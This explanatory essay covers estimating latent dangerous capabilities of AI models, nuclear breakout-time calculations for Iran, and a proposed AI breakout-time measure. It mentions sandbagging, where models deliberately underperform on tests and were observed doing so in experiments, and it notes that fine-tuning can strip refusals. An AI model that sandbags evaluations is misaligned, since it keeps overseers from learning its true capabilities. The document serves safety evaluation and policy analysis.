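# Measuring latent dangerous capabilities in AI models

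## What a latent capability is and why ordinary tests miss it

A latent capability is something an AI model does not ordinarily do but could be made to do for far less than the cost of training a new model. This matters most for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Companies and governments test new models for these abilities before release, and companies have often treated a low score as a reason to release the model. But a test only records what a model did with one set of prompts and tools and a limited amount of computing time. People who get hold of the model later may have better tools, more money and the means to train it further. Measuring a latent capability means estimating how much more they could get the model to do. Arms control analysts face a similar problem with states that have no nuclear weapon but could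 build one. They often estimate a state's "breakout time", which is how long it would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb.

### From pre-training to tools

Most of the models at issue are language models, programs that take in text and respond with more text. Each contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes pre-training as a process in which the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

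After pre-training, the developer trains the model further on a smaller body of data or tasks, a cheaper step known as fine-tuning. This can mean showing the model good answers, or rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, which is reinforcement learning. Much of how a model responds comes from this stage, including its habit of refusing requests that the developer considers harmful. Anyone who can fine-tune the model again can change how it responds, for a small fraction of the cost of pre-training.

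People can also affect what a model achieves without changing its weights. They can write a better prompt, which is the text that sets the task, or let the model work longer before it answers. Evaluators usually measure this work in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Another way is to build scaffolding, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, place the scaffold between the model and the outside world, where it passes information in and converts the model's text into actions. A model with a scaffold is an agent, and it can do things that the model alone can only describe.

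Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance by any of these means, including fine-tuning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which does a great deal of this work, describes it as "part science, part craft" in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Methods that succeed with one model or task often transfer poorly to the next, which makes it hard to determine a model's limits with a standard procedure.

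### Capability, propensity and behaviour

A model has a capability, roughly, if it would usually succeed at the task if it tried. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young contrast this with a propensity, which is what the model tends to do. For example, a model may be able to explain how to make a weapon but decline to do so.

The definition draws on philosophy, particularly Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Most of the difficulty comes from the word "tried". Evaluators can't directly observe whether a language model is trying, so they use elicitation as a substitute. They arrange the prompt, the tools and sometimes the training so that they all favour success, and then see what the model does.

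*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example of how a test score can mix up capability and bias. An AI system with a bias towards red must pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight bias makes the system choose wrongly, although it can count perfectly well. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, the same bias no longer matters. A tester who used only the first pair of pots might conclude that the system cannot compare two numbers.

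A model's observed behaviour, whether in ordinary use or in a given test, therefore depends on its capability, its propensity and the circumstances. Neither capability nor propensity can be used as a measure of the other. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that put models under pressure to use harmful tools, found general capability "largely decoupled" from safety propensity. A record of cautious answers is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

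### Four reasons an ability may not appear

The simplest reason ordinary tests miss a capability is refusal. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the example of a model that has a working web connection but replies that, as a language model, it cannot use the internet. The reply is false, and it is the only reason the research task fails. METR puts ethical refusals in the same class, because a small amount of fine-tuning is likely to remove them. In its guidelines, METR calls such failures "spurious" and tells evaluators to fix them and rerun the task, or to count the run as a success. An attentive person with no expertise in the task can usually spot these failures, because the model keeps making the same mistake in the same direction.

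Sometimes a test misses a capability that the model isn't deliberately hiding, because the test is weak. For example, a bug in the scaffold may cut off half the instructions, or the agent may submit its answer unchecked with most of its token budget unspent. Better prompts, better tools and more computing time expose this kind of hidden ability without changing the weights. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a security test in which GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt.

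Giving a model more computing time can be enough to reveal capabilities that ordinary tests miss. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens lifted scores on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On a set of health questions, however, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing time helps when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code, but helps little when feedback is weak.

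An ability may also be partly formed, so that no prompt brings it out reliably but a little training would complete it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small model on one algebra problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. Training on single problems of this kind raised its score on a standard test of 500 mathematics questions from 36.0% to as much as 73.6%, which matched the result of training on 1,209 problems. The model could not have learned that much mathematics from one problem, so most of what it could do after training must have been in the weights already.

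It is less clear how much of that gain came from better mathematics. Wang and colleagues found that for some training problems, the improvement may come mainly from the model learning to format its answers so that the marking program can read them. If so, the model already had the full ability, and the test missed it because of inadequate prompting rather than a lack of training.

A second experiment, reported in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), needs the same care. Adjusting just 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a model with over 7 billion weights raised its accuracy on simple mathematical word problems from 76% to 91%. However, the model scored 88.2% before this training in another set-up in the same paper, which leaves a gain of less than four points. Similar problems may also have been in the model's pre-training data. The results on harder tests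 are more persuasive. Averaged over six tests, adjusting 13 numbers raised the score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while retraining every weight raised it to 55.2%. The small adjustment therefore achieved about two thirds of the gain from full retraining, though this figure is rough because the untrained and fully retrained scores come from another team's work.

The remaining reason ordinary tests miss a capability is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. For example, a model might multiply correctly for ordinary users but give wrong answers whenever the prompt looks like an official examination. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have observed models underperforming on tests in experiments. Better tools and a longer time limit will not help. The usual proposal is to fine-tune the model on correct answers until it also produces them under test conditions. This is easy for multiplication,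 but Barnett and Thiergart point out that if a model could find a type of security flaw that no human has ever found, nobody would have the correct answers to train it on.

These failures all look alike on a score sheet, so somebody has to read the transcripts to tell them apart. Under METR's procedure, evaluators fix the spurious failures, make an honest attempt to remove the rest through training or engineering on a separate practice set, and count any that remain as real failures. They also treat an oddly low score on easy tasks as a warning that the elicitation went wrong. The procedure is sensible, but METR describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not tested experimentally whether failures fall into these categories. Misclassifying failures can lead evaluators to underestimate or overestimate a model. On its *Resources* page, METR warns that an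 evaluator who wrongly dismisses real failures as spurious will overestimate the model.

### What a failed test leaves open

If a model completes a test task without having memorised the solution or guessed luckily, it has the ability to do that task, though its success may not carry over to the messier real one. A failure shows that the model failed with those particular prompts, tools, budget and weights, any of which could change, so it gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have elicited a model's full capability.

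Chance is one reason ordinary tests miss latent capabilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calculates that if a model fails all 128 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be about 2.3%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of attempts). A product that worked that rarely would be useless, but someone who could make a hundred attempts and recognise a right answer would have about a 90% chance of getting one. This calculation covers only bad luck under the tested conditions, not what a better scaffold or a week of fine-tuning would do.

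Release decisions still relied on models failing tests for dangerous capabilities. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from around January 2025, called this reasoning "safety-through-incompetence": if the AI can't do dangerous things, it must be safe to release. The argument was already weakening as scores rose. During 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

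A model's failure is stronger evidence of a limit if a skilled team has first fine-tuned it, built tools for it and raised its budget until the score stopped climbing than if it has only failed a quiz. Barnett and Thiergart, who are about as sceptical as anyone on this subject, accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse, provided that they are better at elicitation than the attackers they worry about. For misuse, then, the limit on what a model can do always depends on who is using it. Barnett and Thiergart do not extend their concession to an AI system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out.

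### Who needs the estimate

Latent capabilities are hardest to estimate when a developer publishes its model's weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it privately and fine-tune it, which makes its safeguards much easier to remove. The developer cannot recall the model either. Websites can delete their copies, but Bengio and colleagues note that determined people will have kept their own. The estimate therefore has to cover everything that anyone might do to the weights, including with scaffolds and training methods not yet invented.

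With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and serves users through an interface. Users can still write clever prompts and build scaffolds, and some companies also allow limited fine-tuning. METR considers it hard to set an upper limit on what prompting and tools might achieve even for a closed model, because the public will try many approaches that the developer's testers did not. But the developer can watch for misuse, close accounts and tighten safeguards after release, so it can still respond if it underestimated the model's capabilities, which it could not do if it had released the weights.

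Theft turns the second situation into the first, with a more capable model and probably a more capable attacker. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A developer worried about theft cannot rely on its interface for protection. It has to consider what a few experts with a large budget could do with direct access to the weights, and outsiders know little about what such people, some of them working for states, can do.

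A regulator that wants to set a capability threshold, a level of ability above which stronger safeguards become compulsory, needs scores that are comparable across companies. AISI measures the length of cybersecurity tasks, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, this length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the token budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million. If the threshold were eight hours, the choice of budget would determine whether these models exceeded it. The regulator must also allow for the possibility that a developer has adjusted a model to fail the test's specific tasks while leaving most of the underlying ability in place.

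The answer varies even among attackers. AISI separates them by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. A laboratory may be able to make dangerous use of a model that is harmless in an amateur's hands. Each of these parties needs to know how far a particular actor could take a model beyond its recorded score, and how much money, data, computing power and skill that would require.

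## How nuclear breakout time is calculated and how well it has worked

Some researchers have proposed estimating a breakout time for AI models, but most of the experience with the measure comes from Iran's nuclear programme. The core of the estimate is a simple calculation about centrifuges. Analysts disagree much more about how closely the result tracks a state's distance from a usable weapon than about the calculation itself.

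### Enrichment and the significant quantity

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235 (U-235), the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. Iran has done this with gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas fast enough to partly separate the heavier atoms from the lighter ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5% U-235, fuel for research reactors can contain 20%, and weapons typically use about 90%.

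A single centrifuge does very little enrichment, so a plant links many of them into a cascade. Uranium enters the cascade as feed and leaves in two streams: the product, which is richer in U-235 than the feed, and the tails, which are poorer.

Analysts also need a figure for how much material one bomb takes, and most use the "significant quantity" defined by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. This is roughly the amount with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For highly enriched uranium (at least 20% U-235), it is an amount containing 25 kg of U-235, or about 27.8 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment. The figure is a convention for inspectors, and the amount in real bombs varies. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) notes that experienced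 nuclear states have built warheads with less, while Iran would probably need the full quantity or more because it would waste some in manufacture.

### Separative work

How much a centrifuge raises the enrichment of its gas is a poor measure of its output, because it depends on what goes in. The Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* points out that a centrifuge filled with a single pure isotope enriches nothing, although it runs exactly as it would with a mixture. In 1941 the physicist Paul Dirac solved this problem by giving each mixture a "value" that depends on its composition. The work a centrifuge does is then the value it adds.

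The value function follows from one requirement, which Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, sets out: a machine's separative power must not depend on the material it happens to be processing. This forces the second derivative of the function to equal 1/[x(1 − x)]², where x is the fraction of U-235. The standard solution is

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

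and the separative work needed for a given job is

S = P·V(x_p) + W·V(x_w) − F·V(x_f)

Here F, P and W are the masses of the feed, the product and the tails (W stands for waste), and x_f, x_p and x_w are the fractions of U-235 in each. Total uranium and U-235 are both conserved, so F = P + W and F·x_f = P·x_p + W·x_w. With masses in kilograms, the work is in separative work units (SWU). SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* explains that an SWU measures effort, not energy. A plant's capacity is the number of SWU it can do in a year, so dividing the work by the capacity gives the time in years.

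Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the start. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are U-235 and 993 are U-238. If no U-235 were lost, a plant would have to remove about 988 of the U-238 atoms to reach 60% enrichment, and only about four more to reach 90%.

### A worked example

Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% just before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. In *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), the Princeton physicist Rob Goldston calculated that enriching all of it to 90% would take only 564 separative work units (SWU).

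A tails concentration of 20% reproduces this figure. The two balance equations give 251.9 kg of product and 189.0 kg of tails. The value function is 1.758 for the product (at 90%), 0.832 for the tails (at 20%) and 0.081 for the feed (at 60%). Multiplying each mass by its value gives 443 for the product, 157 for the tails and 36 for the feed. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 564.

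Goldston estimates that Iran had already done about 55,330 SWU of work to produce this stock, so the remaining step would take about 1% as much. The 251.9 kg of product would contain nine significant quantities, each about one weapon's worth and needing about 62 SWU more. Goldston estimated from IAEA data that a cascade of 175 IR-6 centrifuges, one of Iran's more advanced types, could do 912 SWU a year. One cascade would therefore produce a weapon's worth about every 25 days, and two would halve the time.

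Breakout estimates depend on assumptions that are rarely stated alongside the headline figure. Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, assume that a bomb needs only 20 kg of 90% uranium, yet they calculate 96 SWU per bomb instead of 62, mainly because they set the tails at 1%, which means extracting nearly all the U-235. They also treat the "up to 60%" stock as 54% on average. On their figures, the same cascade would need 38 days per bomb, but each bomb would use about 34 kg of the stock, compared with about 49 kg in Goldston's calculation. A state with plenty of 60% uranium and few centrifuges would follow Goldston's route, because it could spare the U-235 left in the tails.

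Iran had far more than one cascade. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that in May 2025 its two main plants could together do about 130 SWU a day, enough to enrich uranium for five weapons in about a week. They call this a theoretical minimum and expect the real time would have been longer, since machines break and operators may not use all of them. That month the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran would need "probably less than one week" to produce enough uranium for the first weapon.

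### The twelve-month target in the 2015 Iran deal

A decade earlier, negotiators had used the same calculation in reverse, starting with the breakout time they wanted and working out what Iran could keep. In 2013, Iran was running more than 10,000 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges and had about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%. Analysts put its breakout time at two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran concluded in 2015 with six powers and the European Union, aimed to raise this to at least a year.

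The deal restricted each quantity that goes into the calculation. Iran could enrich uranium with only 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years, which limited the work it could do in a year. For fifteen years it could not enrich above 3.67%. This cap mattered because getting to 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. Over the same fifteen years, its stock of enriched uranium could not exceed the equivalent of 300 kg of gas at 3.67%. Only about two thirds of the gas's mass is uranium, so this stock contained about 7 kg of U-235. That is less than a third of a significant quantity, so Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium.

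Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, provided figures for a rough check in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015). Producing one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU, and an IR-1 centrifuge does between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. At the higher rate, 5,060 centrifuges would need just under twelve months. A lower rate would lengthen this, and using the permitted stock of partly enriched uranium would shorten it. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to breakout calculations, puts the resulting breakout time at no less than twelve months for more than a decade.

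Independent estimates could still differ a good deal. Shortly before the deal, Heinonen calculated that 6,500 IR-1s and 500 kg of low-enriched gas would give a breakout time of seven to eight months. A 2015 Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) article cites another group's calculation that 6,000 IR-1s and 500 kg would give a year. The small difference in the number of machines cannot explain the gap, so the two calculations must have used different assumptions. Heinonen said it was important to know which assumptions the US government had used. The government could test its assumption for the IR-1, at least, because it reportedly had a cascade of the machines.

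The choice of one year was based on policy rather than physics. Jon Wolfsthal, an official in the Obama White House, later wrote that the goal was to leave enough time "to generate an international response". Detecting a violation would use up some of that time. Heinonen estimated that inspectors would notice within about two weeks if Iran made no attempt to hide it. If Iran did try to hide it, they would need at least two months to take and analyse environmental samples, and at least another month for a second round and Iran's explanations. There was also a domestic motive. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the timeline was "helpful in explaining the deal and selling it politically", according to the April 2026 version of *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*.

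FPRI made the more technical objection that the calculation assumed Iran would add no centrifuges during the year it was racing for a bomb, and would keep giving up its surplus low-enriched uranium until the race began. A government planning a breakout could invent a delay in shipping the surplus abroad and let its stock grow. Its breakout time would already be falling before outsiders could be sure that anything was wrong, which could take some time.

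The limits kept Iran's estimated breakout time near the original twelve months while Iran observed them. The US Director of National Intelligence still gave a similar estimate in January 2019. But the United States had left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. Estimates fell to between three and six months by June 2020, and to as little as one week by March 2022. US officials also said that a return to the deal would no longer restore the full year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. Iran would keep that knowledge even if it scrapped the machines and shipped out the uranium.

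### What the calculation leaves out

After enriching enough gas for a weapon, Iran would still have to turn it into metal, make the other components, assemble them and fit the result to a missile. In 2015, US intelligence thought that this work, known as weaponization, would take about a year and could go on alongside enrichment, which would also take a year. A bomb would therefore take about a year. By 2022, breakout time, which covers only enrichment, had fallen roughly fifty-fold to a week. The estimated time to a bomb had hardly changed, because a State Department official still put weaponization at about a year.

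Estimates of weaponization are much rougher than estimates of enrichment. In March 2023 the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Mark Milley, testified that Iran would need "several months" to produce a weapon, but he did not explain his assumptions. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 gave a figure of about two years. Before the June 2025 strikes, according to sources quoted in the Miami Herald in May 2026, US agencies believed that Iran could produce the uranium and build a bomb in about three to six months. After the strikes they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year. Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) found the estimate broadly unchanged after two more months of war.

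Measuring the time to a single bomb is also odd, because a country that tested its only bomb would have none left. The Arms Control Association considers it "highly improbable" that Iran would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for one weapon, since it would be "staking everything on the perfect performance of one untested system". FPRI therefore separates nominal breakout time, the time to produce one significant quantity, from effective breakout time, the time to produce enough material to be reasonably sure of a deployable weapon. It doubts that Iran could safely rely on even three bombs' worth. With Goldston's single cascade, producing that much would take 75 days instead of 25, giving other governments more time to notice and react.

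But secret plants could make breakout faster than estimated, because the usual calculation counts only the plants that a state has declared. US agencies long thought that Iran was more likely to use covert ones. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that 3,000 of Iran's second-generation centrifuges would fit into a space about twice the size of an ice hockey rink and could turn natural uranium into enough material for one weapon in four months. If Iran smuggled in part of its enriched stock, this would take only days or weeks. Heinonen lists earlier surprises, including hidden programmes in Iraq and Libya, a reactor in Syria and a centrifuge plant in North Korea.

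Lincy and Milhollin also observe that no country has ever diverted material from inspected plants and rushed to build a bomb. Inspections and the threat of attack may deter countries from trying. Without such a case, nobody has been able to compare a breakout estimate with the time a breakout took. Analysts can check parts of the calculation, such as the output of a centrifuge, but not the whole.

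Breakout time also doesn't measure intent. Iran's breakout time fell sharply between 2019 and 2020, yet the Arms Control Association saw no sign that its leaders had moved towards building a bomb. Ford (2024) argues in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* that almost any reasonably sophisticated state could build a bomb if it really wanted to, but that few people worry about Germany, even though it is part of a uranium enrichment consortium.

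A short breakout time can also change what other states do. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), a study of Iran's strategy from 2023 to 2025, concludes that the programme "invited, rather than deterred, strategic attack". Iran had already been close to weapons-grade enrichment for years when Israel decided to strike in June 2025. According to the study, Iran's expanded weaponization work, which breakout time does not measure, played a large part in that decision.

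### Attempts at a broader measure

Nuclear latency is a broader concept than breakout time. It is how quickly a state without nuclear weapons could build one if it chose to, so measuring it means considering everything the state would need. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2010) reviewed the main attempts to measure it and thought poorly of most of them.

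Some researchers built indices from national statistics. In 1984 Stephen Meyer chose ten indicators of the ability to make a bomb, using proxies for those that were hard to observe. Meyer treated three years of running a research reactor as evidence that a state had nuclear engineers. A car industry together with the manufacture of radios and televisions could serve as evidence that it had experts in explosives and electronics. By this method, 34 states had a latent capability in 1982. Richard Stoll later updated the list and counted 48 for 1992, but Stoll also dropped the requirement that a state have its own uranium, assuming that anyone could buy it.

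Stoll called the indicators "necessary conditions", meaning that a state lacking any one of them could not build a bomb. North Korea lacked several, so it did not count as capable in 1992, although the IAEA had discovered that it had been removing plutonium-bearing fuel from a reactor. Explosives expertise may be necessary, but car factories are only a sign that a country probably has it, and a country without them can still train experts.

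An index that Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke published in 2007 had the same weakness. In its data for 2001, North Korea lacked three of the seven indicators (chemical engineers, nitric acid production and explosives specialists). Trinidad and Tobago ranked higher because it lacked only uranium and any experience with a research reactor. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa also fell short of full capability, although it had built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s and still held 450 to 600 kg of highly enriched uranium.

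When an index adds up indicators, plenty of nitric acid can offset a lack of uranium in a state's score, though it could not in a real weapons programme. Sagan's main complaint is that the indices gave too little weight to fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb requires.

Engineers did better in that respect. Sagan reviewed three studies: a 1977 book by Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues, a 2006 article by Robert Harney and colleagues, and a 2005 report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). Harney's team broke a uranium bomb project into 196 tasks and estimated how long it would take at normal speed and as a crash programme. PNNL collected the histories of real programmes, including failed ones. The table gives the estimates for uranium and for reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel.

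| Study | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wohlstetter | Advanced industry, fissile material in hand | First bomb | 1 year |
| Wohlstetter | A reactor, but fissile material only in its fuel | First bomb | 4 years |
| Wohlstetter | No nuclear infrastructure | First bomb | 6 years or more |
| Harney | 120 tonnes of uranium concentrate | Six bombs | 260 weeks (crash) to 338 weeks (normal) |
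| Harney | A prototype enrichment plant | First bomb | 216 weeks |
| PNNL | A new centrifuge programme | Significant amounts of material | 14 years on average |
| PNNL | A new reprocessing programme | Significant amounts of material | 10 years on average |

The estimates look inconsistent partly because they have different end points. But that doesn't explain why PNNL's historical average for centrifuges is more than twice as long as Harney's estimate for a normal programme, since PNNL's average stops at the material, while Harney's estimate includes six finished bombs. Wohlstetter and Harney both worked from American experience, which Sagan thinks could bias the results either way. The estimates may be too short for states less competent than the United States was, but too long for states that skip the careful testing Harney allows for. PNNL's averages avoid this problem, but they mix early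 programmes with later ones that faced stricter export controls. They also count only the countries that succeeded, which were 7 of the 18 that took an interest in centrifuges, if success means producing material in quantity.

Breakout time also depends heavily on what a state is trying to build. Outside observers often said that Japan could have a bomb within six months to a year. An internal Japanese government study reportedly estimated three to five years, because it assumed that Japan would build a miniaturised warhead for a missile and new plants to supply the material. How well a programme is run also matters, and is hard to predict. Romania's programme failed under Elena Ceaușescu, the president's wife, who hired scientists largely for their willingness to support her bid for a Nobel Prize. Iraq's programme under Saddam Hussein was also badly run, but inspectors found after the 1991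 Gulf War that it had come much closer to a bomb than the CIA had thought.

Sagan concluded that any general measure of nuclear latency is "likely to be a chimera". Two states that start with the same technology may take very different lengths of time to build a bomb.

Later work has not overturned this. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) identifies 31 states that had the capacity to build nuclear weapons between 1939 and 2012, of which 10 acquired them. This gives a useful base rate, as about two thirds of the states that could build a bomb did not, but it does not show how long any of them would have taken. The dataset also offers preliminary evidence that states with this capacity are less likely to be targeted in military disputes. The 2025 attacks on Iran are an exception, though one case cannot refute a statistical tendency.

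NSSPI, a nuclear security centre at Texas A&M University, tried to predict the time itself, which is harder. Its model was to simulate every possible route to a deliverable weapon, taking into account the state's technology, resources and motivation. The team planned to validate the model against all known weapons programmes, and a 2021 master's thesis applied it to India's. But there are few programmes to validate it against, and researchers already know how each one ended. Including motivation also means that a change of government could suddenly alter a state's latency even if its equipment stayed the same. Inspectors can count centrifuges but have no comparable way to measure motivation.

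### The case for a narrow measure

Sagan's argument is much stronger against a general index than against breakout time. The indices failed mainly because they neglected fissile material, and breakout time measures how fast a state can make it. Sagan also advises analysts to pay attention to their assumptions about a state's starting point and goal. A good breakout estimate includes both, for example "from 440.9 kg at 60%, with one cascade of 912 SWU a year, to one significant quantity in the form of gas". Its scope may be limited, but another analyst can redo the calculation and see which assumption to dispute.

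That question is a good choice partly because producing the material is arguably the hardest part of building a bomb, as the Arms Control Association accepts despite its criticism. It is also the part outsiders can best observe, because it needs large plants where inspectors can count the machines and weigh the uranium. Weaponization can take place in small laboratories that are much easier to hide. Breakout time is therefore roughly how long other governments have to act while they can still see what is going on, even if the bomb itself is a year away.

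Comparing estimates for the same country over time also removes some of the error. The estimates for Iran rose from two or three months to twelve, then fell to a week. All of them left out weaponization and secret plants, but these omissions largely cancel when the estimates are compared with each other, and the deal clearly lengthened the time needed at the declared plants. The omissions do not cancel in an estimate of how soon Iran could have a bomb, or in a comparison of Iran with Japan.

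Even the narrow measure depends on inspections. The IAEA has been unable to monitor Iran's manufacture of centrifuges since February 2021, so Goldston considers it credible that Iran has a hidden cascade. Iran has not allowed inspectors back into the bombed sites since June 2025. It had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, November 2026) quoted a confidential report in which the agency said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Goldston's estimate of 25 days per bomb still holds for one working cascade, but nobody outside Iran can confirm whether Iran has one.

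## Theory of breakout time for an AI model

A nuclear breakout estimate is based on what a country starts with, how fast it can work and what it is trying to make. An estimate for an AI model needs the same kinds of information: which model someone starts from, what resources they can use on it, and which score counts as dangerous.

### Definitions and an invented example

Take any way of raising a model's score on a test and call it a route. A route r has a cost c(r), a duration d(r) and a resulting score s(r). Leaving the model alone also counts as a route, one that costs nothing and gives the score the test recorded. (These symbols are a convenience, not standard notation.)

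Reachable capability is the best score within a budget B:

R(B) = max s(r), over all routes with c(r) ≤ B

Unlocking cost is the least it takes to reach a threshold T:

C(T) = min c(r), over all routes with s(r) ≥ T

C(T) and R(B) describe the same curve, since a budget B is enough to reach T exactly when C(T) ≤ B. The elicitation gap at budget B is R(B) minus the recorded score.

Breakout time also depends on who is trying. For an actor a, it is

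b_a(T) = min d(r), over all routes with s(r) ≥ T that a can carry out

Whether an actor can carry out a route depends on money, data, computing power and skill, and on whether the actor has the weights.

Suppose a model scores 30% on a test of some dangerous skill, and experts put the danger threshold at 60%. All the numbers in this example are invented. Evaluators try three ways of raising the score:

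| Route | Cost | Duration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | $0 | none | 30% |
| Better prompts | $1,000 | 3 days | 38% |
| New scaffold | $8,000 | 3 weeks | 52% |
| Fine-tuning | $40,000 | 6 weeks | 66% |

With $12,000, the best reachable score is 52%, so the elicitation gap is 22 points. With $50,000, the best reachable score is 66%. The unlocking cost C(60%) is $40,000. A group that has $50,000 and knows how to fine-tune has a breakout time of six weeks. A group with $12,000 has no breakout time, because no route it can afford reaches 60%.

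Suppose combining the scaffold with a short round of fine-tuning would bring the model to 62% in eight weeks for $10,000, but the evaluators never thought of it. The true unlocking cost would be a quarter of what they reported. The poorer group, which looked harmless, could cross the threshold in eight weeks. The richer group's breakout time would stay the same because it already had a faster route.

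Evaluators who miss a route will tend to overestimate the unlocking cost and the breakout time. C(T) is the minimum over all routes, but evaluators can take the minimum only over the routes they tried. Adding a route to that list can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it, so missing one can't make either estimate too low.

Other mistakes can make the estimate too low. The evaluators may be more skilled than the group they are standing in for, or they may have a version of the model that never refuses. The group would then need more money or time than the evaluators reported. A test that is easier than the real task also makes a model look closer to the threshold than it is.

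Breakout time for uranium is the separative work required divided by the plant's capacity. No similar formula converts cost into time for an AI model. Ten times the money will not necessarily make fine-tuning ten times faster, because an engineer often has to see the result of one run before planning the next. Evaluators therefore need to estimate cost and duration separately and state the conditions for both, for example "from the published weights, with one skilled engineer and $50,000, to 60% on this test".

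### The time to detect and respond

Six weeks is a long breakout time if someone will notice and stop the attempt within a fortnight, and a short one if nobody will notice for a year. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this comparison into a formal model of two countries that agree to pause AI development. If the country that is behind secretly resumes work, the leader has to find out and restart its own programme before the other catches up. The detection delay plus the restart delay must therefore be shorter than the catch-up time. (If the pause is due to end sooner than that, the time left takes the place of the two delays.)

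In Gan's model, the time a follower needs to catch up with the leader shrinks during the pause, although neither country's AI improves. Both countries keep accumulating chips and their computing power doubles every six months, so a country that starts cheating later makes faster progress. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats immediately, 8.61 months if it waits a year, and 5.74 months if it waits two. Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would therefore be too late if it began a year into the pause, though they would be in time if it began at the start. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months instead of 12 if it cheated immediately.

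Gan took these inputs from an illustrative scenario rather than from measurements, and the countries in Gan's model are developing new systems, not unlocking finished ones. But the mechanism also applies to finished systems. An actor who acquires more chips can shorten the breakout time of an unchanged model.

Deterring a breakout takes less monitoring than preventing one. With the payoffs Gan chose, a 32% chance that inspectors catch the cheat in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, though a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Deterrence depends on a government having something to lose if the agreement collapses, so it offers little protection against a terrorist group.

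While a developer keeps a model's weights closed, it can shut suspicious accounts within hours, so even a breakout time of a few weeks may be manageable. Once it publishes the weights, it can neither see an attempt nor take the model back, so it cannot intervene, however long the breakout time is. The breakout time then only gives other people time to protect themselves, for instance by repairing the software flaws that the model could exploit. If their repairs take six months and the breakout time is six weeks, the model will be dangerous for more than four months.

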